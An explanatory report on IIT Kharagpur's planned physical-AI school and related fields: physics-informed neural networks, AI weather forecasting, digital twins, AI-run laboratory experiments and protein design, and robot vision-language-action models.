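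The table compares the two Kharagpur schools with donor-named AI schools at other IITs. IIT Madras' *Bodhan AI*, a page about a national project on AI in education, dates that institute's school to 2024 and still calls it a school, although AskIITM describes it as a department. The Madras and Kanpur schools both carry the Wadhwani name, but Sunil Wadhwani, a graduate of IIT Madras, paid for the first, and his brother Romesh's foundation is supporting the second.

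| School | Year | Donor | Gift | Degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yardi School of Artificial Intelligence, IIT Delhi | 2020 | Anant Yardi | $10 million | Yes |
| Wadhwani School of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, IIT Madras | 2024 | Sunil Wadhwani | ₹110 crore | Yes |
| Wadhwani School of Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Systems, IIT Kanpur | Announced 2025 | Wadhwani Foundation | Not known | Planned, BTech to PhD |
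| Jyoti Chatterjee School, IIT Kharagpur | Announced March 2026 | Jyoti Chatterjee | Up to $5 million | Not its main purpose |
| Benjamin Gupta School of Physical AI, IIT Kharagpur | Announced October 2026 | Vinod Gupta family and an anonymous alumnus | ₹22.5 crore | Yes, in the existing AI department; new ones need approval |

The table omits some schools, such as the schools of data science and AI at IIT Guwahati and IIT Roorkee named after the Mehta Family Foundation, an American charity. AI schools named after donors are now familiar at IITs. Only the Gupta school has "physical AI" in its name, and its donors are giving the smallest known sum in the table.

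### How much of the claim holds up

On the public record, IIT BHU was the first to use the name. Other institutes taught robotics before Kharagpur did, and IIT Kanpur had already announced a school that combines a degree-granting department with robotics research. Kharagpur's claim could still be true in some sense, because IIT BHU's school may be little more than a web page and IIT Kanpur's has a broader remit.

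IIT Kharagpur has a budget, identified funding sources, a signed memorandum and a department with students, none of which IIT BHU has shown. At most, the evidence supports the claim that Kharagpur's is apparently the first Indian school named for physical AI to have both a published budget and an existing department that offers degrees.

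## Physics-informed machine learning and scientific AI

Physics-informed machine learning combines known equations with data. It helps most when measurements are scarce and the equations are reliable, such as when doctors want to know the pressure inside an artery but can measure only the speed of the blood. If engineers already know the equations and all the starting conditions, conventional simulation is usually faster. Scientific AI is a broader field, and its models don't have to contain any equations. The leading AI weather models, among the field's clearest successes, learn mainly from decades of records.

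### How an equation enters the training

Many physical laws are differential equations, which relate a quantity to the rate at which it changes. In u′ = −u, for instance, u could be the amount of a decaying substance and u′ its rate of change, so the substance disappears at a rate equal to the amount left. If the initial amount is 1, the exact solution is u = e⁻ᵗ, where t is time.

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a time, and usually a position, as its input and gives an estimate of u as its output. Its designers put the equation into the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

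loss = λ₁ × data misfit + λ₂ × equation misfit + λ₃ × boundary misfit

For the decaying substance, the three terms are:

- The data misfit is the average of (u − measured value)² over the times at which someone has measured the substance.
- The equation misfit is the average of (u′ + u)² over a set of chosen times, which engineers call collocation points.
- The boundary misfit is (u(0) − 1)², because the amount at the start must be 1. In a problem that involves space, this term also covers the edges, such as a fixed temperature at each end of a rod.

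The software can calculate u′ from the network, so the collocation points need no measurements. A PINN can therefore train on very little data, or on none if the equation and boundary conditions fully determine the solution.

The three λs are weights, separate from the network's own adjustable numbers, that set how much each term counts. Choosing them badly can ruin the result. For example, the flat line u = 0 satisfies u′ = −u at every moment but starts at 0 instead of 1. If λ₃ is very small, training may settle close to that line. No method of choosing the weights is reliable. *PINNeval* (von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer, 2026) compared five methods on nine equations. A method that keeps adjusting the weights to balance the terms' influence on training did best on five equations, and fixed weights did best on three. Two of the other methods failed to train at all on some equations.

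### A worked example

The same idea works without a neural network. Take the trial curve u = 1 + at + bt², which has only two adjustable numbers, a and b. It equals 1 at t = 0 whatever a and b are, so it meets the boundary condition automatically. Its rate of change is u′ = a + 2bt. With no data to fit, the only remaining task is to make u′ + u equal zero at two collocation points, t = 0 and t = 1:

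- At t = 0, a + 1 = 0, so a = −1.
- At t = 1, (a + 2b) + (1 + a + b) = 0, so b = 1/3.

The curve is therefore u = 1 − t + t²/3. At t = 1 it gives 0.333, against a true value of 0.368, an error of about 9%. At t = 3 it gives 1, against a true value of 0.050. The curve falls until t = 1.5 and then rises, which would mean the amount of the substance was increasing. This could happen because the calculation enforced the equation only at t = 0 and t = 1.

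Detecting this failure does not require knowing the true solution. At t = 3, the curve has u′ = 1 and u = 1, so u′ + u is 2 when it should be 0. Between the two collocation points, u′ + u stays within 0.083 of 0. Engineers can check a PINN the same way, at points they did not use in training.

Adding t = 3 as a third collocation point helps, but two adjustable numbers can't satisfy three conditions. The smallest average squared misfit comes from a ≈ −0.806 and b ≈ 0.151. These values give 0.344 at t = 1, a slight improvement, and −0.065 at t = 3, which is much closer to 0.050 than before but impossible for an amount of a substance because it is negative. A neural network has thousands of adjustable numbers, so it can follow the true curve much more closely, but finding the right values for them all is difficult.

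### Neural operators and built-in laws

A PINN usually solves one problem at a time. If an engineer changes the shape of a pipe, they have to retrain the network. A neural operator learns to map the inputs of a family of problems to their solutions. For a metal rod, it could take the present temperature at every point and return the temperatures a minute later. Developers usually train it on many examples that a conventional simulator has already solved. It can then solve a new case very quickly, provided the case resembles those examples.

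Two early designs are still influential. DeepONet uses one network to process the input, such as the starting temperatures, and another to process the place and time of the desired answer, then combines their outputs by multiplying and adding. The Fourier neural operator splits the input into waves of different lengths, adjusts the longer waves using learned numbers and recombines them, repeating this over several layers. Anima Anandkumar, whose team designed the catheter described earlier, pioneered neural operators, and her company's AI model is based on them, according to Business Standard. Developers can also combine neural operators with the physics-informed method by adding an equation misfit to the operator's loss.

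Another approach is to build a physical law into the network's structure. A pendulum without friction, for example, keeps the same total energy as it swings. A Hamiltonian neural network learns a formula for that energy, H, in terms of the pendulum's position q and momentum p. The software then calculates the motion from Hamilton's equations, q′ = ∂H/∂p and p′ = −∂H/∂q. The energy changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)q′ + (∂H/∂p)p′, and substituting Hamilton's equations makes the two terms cancel. The predicted energy therefore stays constant whatever formula the network has learned, apart from small errors from computing the motion in steps.

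The learned formula can still be wrong, and a real pendulum loses energy to friction. Researchers have designed other structures for such cases. *The limits of exactness* (2026) cites networks that preserve symmetries and others in which energy decreases as the physics requires. The simplest built-in rule is a boundary condition, like the 1 in the trial curve above, and *Exact Boundary Enforcement Along Implicit Geometries for Physics-Informed, Deep Learning Problems* (2026) extends this approach to complicated shapes. However, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, caution that exact constraints can require a lot of computation and don't guarantee a better result.

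### Early promise and early failures

Researchers were already solving differential equations with neural networks in the 1990s. Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis named the modern method, and their *Physics-informed neural networks* (2019) made it popular. They used it to solve forward problems, in which the equation and all the conditions are known and only the solution is missing. They also used it for inverse problems, in which some measurements of the solution are available and something else is missing, such as a coefficient in the equation. For example, they recovered the pressure and two coefficients of the flow equations from scattered measurements of a fluid's velocity as it flowed past a cylinder. According to *PINNing hopes on the future*, an article in IIT Madras's science magazine Shaastra, the method grew out of Karniadakis's work on a fast boat for the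 American defence sector, after standard machine learning had failed to model the water around its hydrofoils.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed that the method could easily fail on forward problems. They chose equations with known exact solutions, trained a small PINN at least ten times on each and averaged the errors. One equation describes convection, in which a wave moves at a constant speed without changing shape. The PINN worked for slow waves, but at speeds above 10 its error was almost 100%, about as bad as predicting zero everywhere. On an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, the error reached 93%.

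The network was large enough to represent the right answers, but the equation term made the loss very hard to minimise. Reducing that term's weight made training easier but the solutions worse, because they no longer obeyed the equation. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found two ways to cut the error by a factor of up to 10 to 100 without changing the network. One was to start training with a slow wave and gradually raise its speed. The other was to learn one short stretch of time before moving on to the next.

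*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) is a systematic review of articles that used machine learning to solve an equation from fluid mechanics and compared its speed or computational requirements with those of a conventional solver. It excluded PINNs because conventional solvers were already known to be far faster on forward problems. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a conventional solver, 60 (79%) had made an unfair comparison. Some slowed the conventional solver needlessly by running it at a much higher accuracy than the neural network achieved, and others chose an inefficient solver.

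McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional solvers, which won seven. The Fourier neural operator's reported speed advantage fell from 1,000 times to 7 times. The original comparison had used a conventional solver on a 64-by-64 grid, but a more efficient method needed only 7 by 7 cells. DeepONet went from 24 times faster than the conventional solver to 10 times slower. These figures also leave out the computation needed to produce the training examples and train the network, which is worthwhile only if engineers then solve many similar problems.

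The review is strong evidence against trusting headline speed-ups, though it covers only forward problems in fluid mechanics and articles available by April 2023. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers omit unfavourable results. In a random sample of 60 articles that applied PINNs to fluids, only seven compared the method's speed or computing requirements with those of a conventional solver.

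### Whether the faults have been fixed

By late 2026, better training had greatly improved PINNs' accuracy on standard test equations. Von Bargen and colleagues compared two ways of training them. The first used a large network, 32-bit arithmetic and a recent training method called SOAP. The second used a smaller network and more precise 64-bit arithmetic, and followed SOAP with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope so it can choose better steps. The table gives the median error and running time over five runs for five of the nine equations, on a single NVIDIA H100 chip.

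| Equation | What it describes | Large network, one stage | Small network, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | A travelling wave | 0.0028%, 111 minutes | 0.00002%, 5 minutes |
| Heat | Heat spreading | 0.026%, 49 minutes | 0.000001%, 7 minutes |
| Ginzburg–Landau | Patterns such as spirals | 0.48%, 519 minutes | 0.37%, 18 minutes |
| Rayleigh–Taylor | A heavy fluid sinking into a lighter one | 0.88%, 514 minutes | 0.86%, 70 minutes |
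| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Chaotic motion, as in a flame front | 4.5%, 1,101 minutes | 0.73%, 70 minutes |

The two-stage method brought the error below 1% on all nine equations and was always faster. Choosing the collocation points at random worked about as well as concentrating them where the misfit was large. The gain in accuracy came almost entirely from the quasi-Newton stage, which cut the error on the heat equation by a factor of up to 17,000. However, that stage needs a table of numbers that grows with the square of the network's size, so it suits only fairly small networks.

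Researchers still disagree about why PINNs fail. In *FP64 is all you need* (2025), Xu and colleagues blamed 32-bit arithmetic, whose rounding can make a training method stop too early. Von Bargen and colleagues found that 64-bit arithmetic brought no measurable gain on its own, although the quasi-Newton stage depends on it. These findings are compatible if precision matters mainly to methods that use curvature. But *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (2026) argues that precision and curvature together are not enough. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) blames overfitting, in which a model fits its training points but not the points between them. The two-point curve in the worked example overfits mildly in this way.

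PINNs are still slow, and there is little reason to choose one for an ordinary forward problem. Von Bargen and colleagues compared PINNs only with other PINNs, and none of their nine test problems involved a complicated shape, such as a real engine part. Even their faster method took three minutes on a data-centre chip to solve Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow that a conventional solver can handle in seconds on a laptop. Conventional methods also have a much firmer mathematical theory, which engineers can often use to predict how the error will shrink as they refine the grid.

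### Weather forecasts learned from data

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change. It uses approximate rules for clouds and other features smaller than a cell. An AI weather model skips most of this and learns from past weather data how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's current weather model. The model takes two global snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart, along with recent satellite images, as input and predicts the next six hours. It then uses each prediction as input for the next, out to 15 days. Adding random noise inside the network produces 64 different forecasts, whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. The model is trained to produce a set of forecasts that is close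 to what happened and has the right spread. It runs every hour and gives surface weather on a grid of about 11 kilometres, as fine as that of the best physics-based global models.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physics-based system that forecasters generally regard as the best. In December 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its AI model GenCast had scored better than ECMWF's set of forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead. Rasp and colleagues report that a later model, WeatherNext 3, sets a new record for forecasts of this kind. Such comparisons avoid much of the weak-baseline problem because the baseline is a leading operational system and forecasters can check both sets of forecasts against the weather that followed.

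ECMWF has run an AI forecasting system alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. Kocsis and Baran (2026) report in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* that the AI system is ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. But before statistical correction, the physics-based forecasts were substantially better at every range in their tests.

The UN's World Meteorological Organization is supporting a broader comparison. Eleven institutions contributed forecasts from AI, physics-based and combined models, including a set of 122 ten-day forecasts spread across 2024, a year that was not in the training data of most of the AI models. In their early results, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, found the AI forecasts highly accurate but unrealistically smooth. This is partly because of the usual score. A model that predicts a storm 100 kilometres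 from its true position is penalised twice, once for the storm that wasn't there and once for the one it missed, so models trained on this score learn to blur storms. Many AI models also make tropical cyclones too weak and leave out some of the quantities that weather services need. Newer models have reduced these faults, partly by training on sets of forecasts instead of a single best guess.

Record-breaking weather is a harder test for AI models because their training data contains nothing as extreme. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ECMWF's physics-based model beat several AI models on record heat, cold and wind. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reported that AI models that produce sets of forecasts did better than physics-based models on record heat. The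 earlier AI models may therefore have done worse on extremes more because of how developers trained them than because they lacked physical equations.

### When equations help

Few sciences are as well suited to learning from data as weather forecasting. WeatherNext 3's training data included a global record from 1959 to 2015, with about half a million hourly snapshots, each containing roughly a million points at every level of the atmosphere. New observations arrive constantly, and forecasters can soon check each forecast against the actual weather.

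Even so, WeatherNext 3 relies on physics through its data. Nobody measures the whole atmosphere every hour, so weather centres fill the gaps by combining observations with a physics-based model. WeatherNext 3 trained mostly on these reconstructions, and its forecasts start from them. When Rasp and colleagues added readings from weather stations, the temperature predictions went badly wrong in places with few stations, such as the Himalayas. They corrected this by adding artificial stations with values taken from the reconstructions.

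Physics equations can also correct flaws in an AI weather forecast. In the combined models that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe, the AI's prediction of the large-scale weather steers a physics-based model, which calculates the local detail. The combined forecast keeps much of the AI's accuracy and restores realistic storms and a full set of weather variables.

Scanners give sparse, noisy readings of blood velocity, especially near the artery wall, and cannot directly measure pressure or the friction on the wall. But the equations of fluid flow link these quantities to velocity. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for the High-Resolution Reconstruction of Flow Measurement Indicators* (2026) tested a PINN on two laboratory models, a standard nozzle and an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), but not on patients. In both cases, combining the equations with the measurements gave more accurate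 results than a conventional simulation or the data alone.

PINNs are best suited to inverse problems like this, because a single loss can include the measurements, the equations and the unknown quantities. Karniadakis's group has also used them when part of the equation is missing. In a model of how the body handles sugar, for example, doctors can measure insulin in the blood but not easily in the fluid around cells, where it also matters. However, McGreivy and Hakim note that PINNs don't appear to outperform older grid-based methods on inverse problems either. The main advantage of PINNs may be convenience, since the same program can handle forward and inverse problems without a grid.

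A student or engineer choosing between these methods could start with what is known about the problem. If the equations are reliable and the conditions are complete, a conventional solver is the natural choice, though a neural operator becomes worthwhile when the same kind of problem must be solved thousands of times. If the equations are reliable but the measurements are patchy, a PINN is worth trying against an older inverse method. Learning from data can work best when there are vast records of processes too complicated to calculate in full.

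### IIT Kharagpur's work

IIT Kharagpur's director, Suman Chakraborty, has used physics-informed learning in his research. Shaastra reports that he and his team developed a low-cost, hand-held detector for oral cancer in 2022. A thermal camera photographs the inside of the mouth, and a physics-informed neural network (PINN) solves an inverse problem, using the equations of heat transfer to estimate blood flow in the tissue from the measured temperature. Tumours often change the local blood supply, so the flow can be a sign of disease.

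The physics alone cannot provide a diagnosis, because other conditions can produce a similar pattern of blood flow. Chakraborty's team therefore added doctors' observations of the patient and trained the system to classify the tissue as precancerous, cancerous or neither. Chakraborty also recommends including details such as tobacco use and the temperature and humidity of the mouth. Shaastra does not report how many cancers the device detects or how often it gives a false positive, and a clinic would need both figures before using it.

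Chakraborty told the magazine that the practical answer is to balance AI with physical theory, though some scientists expect AI alone to solve every problem and others consider theory sufficient. His plan for the Gupta school to combine algorithms with scientific knowledge follows the same view. His own field is mechanical engineering, however, and the closest match in the AI department is Adway Mitra's work on climate. To teach physics-informed learning well, the school will probably need engineers who know the equations and conventional solvers, so that students can tell when a neural network is an improvement.

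## Digital twins, sensing and AI-run experiments

A digital twin of a bridge or machine depends on a loop of measuring the object, correcting the model and deciding what to do. AI-run experiments follow a similar loop, in which a program chooses a test, robots or people carry it out, and the result guides the next choice. Either loop can go wrong if a measurement is faulty or the software misreads it.

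### What counts as a digital twin

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), written by a committee of experts, gives a strict definition. A digital twin must:

- mimic the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system
- change as new data arrive from that system
- make predictions that go beyond the available data
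- inform useful decisions.

The committee also requires a two-way link. Measurements of the object correct the model, and the model's predictions lead to changes in the object or in how people measure it. Software can make those changes automatically, or a person can decide on them.

An engineer can simulate a type of waterworks pump to find out how hot its bearing gets at full speed, but the answer will be the same for every pump of that design, old or new. A monitoring dashboard shows a particular pump's actual bearing temperature and may sound an alarm, but it can't predict what will happen if the pump runs for another week. A digital twin uses that pump's readings to adjust the simulation, forecasts the temperature and helps the operator decide whether to slow the pump. If the forecasts never affected a decision, the system would not meet the committee's definition.

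Weather models are a borderline case of digital twins. Forecasters constantly correct them with new observations but can't change the weather. However, the National Academies also count decisions about sensors, so a weather model could qualify if its forecasts determined where an aircraft took its next measurements.

The term "digital twin" emerged at NASA around 2010 to describe a simulation that would mirror the life of an individual aircraft or spacecraft. Much of the early work was on airframes and engines. Researchers now apply the term to cities, farms, nuclear reactors and tumours, and several experts who briefed the committee said it had no agreed definition.

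### Predict, measure, correct, decide

The pump's twin repeats four steps. The correction depends on how much the engineers trust the model and the sensor, and they express this trust as variances. A variance is the average squared error. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical error.

1. **Predict.** The model predicts that the bearing is at 80°C, with a variance of 4, so a typical error is 2°C.
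2. **Measure.** A sensor reads 86°C. Its variance is 2, so its typical error is about 1.4°C.
3. **Correct.** The weight on the sensor's correction is 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3. The new estimate is 80 + 2/3 × (86 − 80) = 84°C, and its variance is (1 − 2/3) × 4 = 1.33.
4. **Decide.** Suppose the operator slows the pump whenever the chance that the bearing is above 85°C exceeds 5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance was 0.6% before the reading and is 19% after it, so the operator slows the pump.

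The new estimate is closer to the sensor's reading because the sensor is more precise than the model. The estimate is also more precise than either alone, with a typical error of about 1.2°C. The next prediction starts from 84°C and takes the slower speed into account. Its variance will normally be larger than 1.33 because the model's forecast of the change adds some error.

This method of correction is called a Kalman filter, after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who published it in 1960. Weather centres use more elaborate methods based on the same principle to reconstruct the state of the atmosphere. A large twin may track thousands of linked quantities, including some that nobody can measure directly, such as wear inside the bearing. If a worn bearing runs hotter, a high temperature reading also raises the estimate of wear.

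### When the sensor is biased

The calculation assumes that the sensor's errors average out to zero. Suppose the model correctly puts the bearing at 80°C, but the sensor always reads 6°C too high. The first correction moves the estimate to 84°C, making it less accurate, but also lowers its variance, making it look more certain. If the temperature stays the same and the sensor reads 86°C ten times, the estimate reaches 85.7°C with a variance of 0.19. The calculated typical error is then 0.4°C, but the real error is 5.7°C. The operator would slow a healthy pump, while a sensor that read too low could hide an overheating bearing.

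Engineers can look for bias by comparing each reading with the prediction. Before the first correction, the gap between them should have a variance of 4 + 2 = 6, and so a standard deviation of about 2.4°C. A gap of 6°C or more would happen by chance only about once in 70 readings, so it is worth checking. By the second reading the gap is an unremarkable 2°C, because the twin has already moved most of the way towards the faulty sensor's reading. An automatic check that uses only the latest gap could therefore miss a persistent fault.

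A second sensor helps if it is unlikely to have the same fault. Two identical sensors on the same hot bracket may both read too high, but an infrared camera pointed at the bearing would probably give a different reading. Combining different instruments like this is called sensor fusion. It is part of advanced sensing, one of the fields IIT Kharagpur lists for the school.

A twin can also help engineers decide where to measure next. Suppose the model's variance is 4 at one bearing and 1 at another, and a portable sensor has a variance of 2. A reading would cut the variance from 4 to 1.33 at the first bearing, but only from 1 to 0.67 at the second. Engineers can therefore work out before measuring that the first reading would remove eight times as much variance. But the second bearing might still be the better one to check if its failure would flood the building.

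Replacing a sensor can make all of these calculations inaccurate, since the new one may have a different bias or variance. The National Academies therefore recommend checking a twin throughout its life, including after changes to the object it models. A model that was accurate for a new pump may be wrong after a mechanic fits a different impeller.

### The evidence for digital twins

Some digital twins have been useful in practice, but the National Academies reported that the people they consulted widely thought the publicity outweighed the evidence of success. Their committee also found no common standard for reporting how thoroughly developers had checked their models or how uncertain the predictions were. It considered many potential uses impossible with the computers then available.

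Accurate predictions are only part of the evidence that a digital twin is useful, because the operator might have made the same decisions without it. A waterworks could use twins to maintain some pumps and keep similar pumps on an ordinary maintenance schedule, then compare breakdowns and costs, including the cost of the sensors and the engineers who maintain the models.

Medical twins are harder to test. The committee gives the example of a cancer patient whose doctors update a model after each scan and use it to plan treatment. Scans may be weeks apart, so the doctors rely on the model for much longer between corrections than the pump's operator does. They also can't see what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. A convincing trial would compare patients treated with and without the twin, and measure their health as well as the model's accuracy.

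### A-Lab and the claim of new materials

In an AI-run laboratory, a program usually predicts the result of each possible experiment and how uncertain that prediction is. It might predict a 60% yield of the desired product for one recipe, give or take 2 points, and 55% for another, give or take 10. The first has the higher predicted yield, but the second could be much better, and testing it would provide more information. A common strategy is to add the uncertainty to the prediction. The second recipe then scores 65 and the first scores 62, so the program tries the second next.

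A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, became the best-known example in November 2023. Its robots make inorganic powders, and its software plans recipes using published experiments, calculations and earlier results. The abstract of the original *Nature* article reported that A-Lab made 41 "novel compounds" from a list of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous operation.

Chemists soon questioned whether A-Lab had identified its products correctly. The laboratory relied on X-ray diffraction, in which the atoms in a powder scatter X-rays into a pattern that helps identify the material. A pattern that seems to show a new material may come from a mixture of two crystal structures, according to Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University. In 2024, Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues argued that A-Lab had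 not discovered any new materials. They thought many of the products were known compounds in which different metal atoms share the same positions at random, whereas the predicted compounds had an orderly arrangement.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023 with more data and defended the results. He accepted that a person could do "a higher-quality refinement", as Chemistry World reported, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

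In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

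The correction reduces A-Lab's success rate from 71% to just over 60%, which is still impressive for 17 days' work. It weakens the claim of discovery more, because the 36 compounds came from a list and may all have been known to chemists already. The dispute also shows why automated interpretation needs to be accurate. If the software mistakes a mixture for the target compound, the laboratory may stop looking for a better recipe and use the false success to plan later experiments, much as the pump's twin learns from a biased sensor.

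### Cheaper proteins

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) described work with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of extracts from broken-up cells instead of in living cells. The language model GPT-5 proposed mixtures, Ginkgo's automated equipment tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round.

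After two months and more than 36,000 mixtures, the test protein cost about 40% less to make than a benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University, according to Scientific American. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that GPT-5 found that a cheap buffer, a chemical that keeps acidity steady, had a surprisingly large effect on the yield. Only two of the 480 plates of experiments GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws.

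The saving is relative to an earlier published recipe. That comparison doesn't show how much of it came from GPT-5's choices and how much from testing so many mixtures, which a simpler search program could also have done with the same robots. People also contributed, and Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against giving AI all the credit.

### AI-designed proteins

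AI can also design the protein itself. Researchers often want a small protein that binds to a target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell, because it might block the target or carry a drug to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reported laboratory evidence of binding to all five targets tested. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes using reasoning and ordinary code. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound.

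The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compared this with the 19% reported in the original article on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. In another test, GPT-6 models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. That task is easier because it starts from a protein known to bind.

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, used its Claude models to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns in which Claude researched each target, decided where a protein should attach, ran specialised open-source design programs and ranked the results. People chose the targets and wrote a 16,000-word guide to the process, but made no design decisions. Two outside laboratories measured the binding without knowing which model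 had produced each design or how Claude had ranked it.

| Source | What designed the proteins | Targets | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 for the shapes, specialised models for the sequences | 5 | 10.9% |
| Shanehsazzadeh | Specialised programs run by Claude | 15 | 27% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because some targets are much harder to bind than others and laboratories can use different thresholds for binding. Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, used its own specialised model and reported success rates of 36–88% for small proteins on five targets. OpenAI's result is most interesting as evidence that a general model can design protein shapes at all. Anthropic's result shows that a general model can manage a project that would normally need an expert.

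Anthropic's test also included a fairer comparison, with an open competition to design proteins that bind to RBX1, part of the cell's system for disposing of unwanted proteins. In the competition, 9 of 245 new designs had succeeded, while Claude's campaigns produced 28 binders from 90 designs. When a laboratory measured Claude's best binder alongside the competition's winner, Claude's bound about eleven times more tightly.

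Binding is only an early step towards a medicine, which must also be safe and reach the right part of the body. Claude made its own decisions, but it delivered its final designs before anyone tested them, so it did not use the laboratory results to decide what to do next. By the Shanghai team's definition, the Ginkgo laboratory is a much clearer example of physical AI than the Claude campaigns.

### What IIT Kharagpur already has

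The institute has a hospital, a medical school and manufacturing laboratories where the Gupta school could test its work. The Dr. Syama Prasad Mookerjee Superspeciality Hospital is on the campus, belongs to a company the institute owns, and is adding specialities in phases. It performed its first surgery in September 2025 and planned to expand towards 220 beds, according to ThePrint's *First surgery conducted successfully at IIT KGP’s new super speciality hospital*.

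The School of Medical Science and Technology already brings medicine and engineering together. Hindustan Times' *IIT Kharagpur becomes first IIT to offer MD programmes* (2026) reports that the institute will offer 12 places across six specialisations in 2026–27. Doctors on these programmes could help the Gupta school choose problems that matter in a clinic and find out whether a model's advice arrives in time to be useful.

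A separate healthcare technology hub, set up in 2019, gives startups and inventors laboratories and technical help. It has helped transfer more than 20 technologies to users such as companies, according to Careers360's *IIT Kharagpur hub facilitates 20+ affordable healthcare technology transfers* (2026). The government's initial funding has ended, so the hub must now cover its running costs from fees, industry support and partnerships. Rediff reported that the Chatterjee school's planned tests in the hospital would also involve the hub and the medical school.

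The institute's Centre of Excellence in Advanced Manufacturing Technology specialises in AI-driven manufacturing. According to The Week's *IIT Kharagpur signs MoU with Swansea University*, the institute's 2025 agreement with Swansea on smart manufacturing and materials grew out of a recommendation by Tata Steel UK.

A machine tool would probably be a better subject for the school's first digital twin than a patient. Students could measure the machine many times a second, fit a faulty sensor on purpose and stop the machine if the twin went wrong. A medical twin would need repeated scans, patients' consent and enough similar cases for a fair comparison, and a young hospital may not have enough cases for some years.

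## Robots and autonomous systems

Most of the latest robots learn largely by copying people. Operators repeatedly guide a robot through a task by remote control, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from camera images and an instruction. The best can now tidy a living room or make a bed in a home that was not in their training data, but they still fail often. Driverless taxis are much further along and have driven hundreds of millions of miles in a few American cities.

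### Perception, planning and control

For decades, engineers divided a robot's work into perception, planning and control. When an arm has to put a cup on a shelf, for example, perception software finds the cup in the camera image and estimates its position and angle. A planner calculates a path that brings the arm to the cup and then to the shelf without hitting anything. A controller runs the motors to move the arm along that path, correcting them as sensors measure the angle of each joint.

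Engineers can test each stage separately, so if the arm hits the shelf, they can check whether the position estimate or the path was wrong. Many factory robots and driverless vehicles still use some version of this pipeline. But an early mistake carries through to the end. If the perception software places the cup three centimetres too far left, the arm will reach for the wrong place even if the planner works correctly.

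Designers also have to decide how the software should describe each object. A position and an angle are enough for a cup, but a crumpled towel has no fixed shape. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, calls explicit descriptions of such objects "brittle and unreliable". Figure instead trained a network to turn images and an instruction directly into motor commands.

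### Inside a vision-language-action model

Figure's network is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 was an early example. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a newer one from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence. This model has about five billion adjustable numbers. Four billion are in a vision-language model that Google had already trained on images and text, and 860 million are in an "action expert", a smaller network that generates the movements.

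To peel a vegetable, the robot repeats this cycle:

1. The software collects images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, with up to six frames from the last few seconds. It also reads the angles of the joints.
2. It adds a prompt that gives the task ("peel vegetables"), the next step ("pick up the peeler") and the desired speed and quality. The prompt can include pictures, generated by another model, of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
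3. The action expert generates a "chunk" of 50 future movements, each a set of target positions for the joints.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these and then switches to a new chunk based on newer images.

Most of Physical Intelligence's robots receive 50 commands a second, so a chunk of 50 commands covers one second. The robot replaces each chunk after 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, so new images change its plan only two or three times a second. Between these updates, a simple controller, much like the last stage of the older pipeline, moves each joint towards its next target.

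Physical Intelligence trains the action expert with a method called flow matching, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them in a few steps until they form one plausible movement. An action expert trained to predict the average of what people did would sometimes fail. If half the operators reached around the left side of a bowl and half around the right, the average path would go through the bowl.

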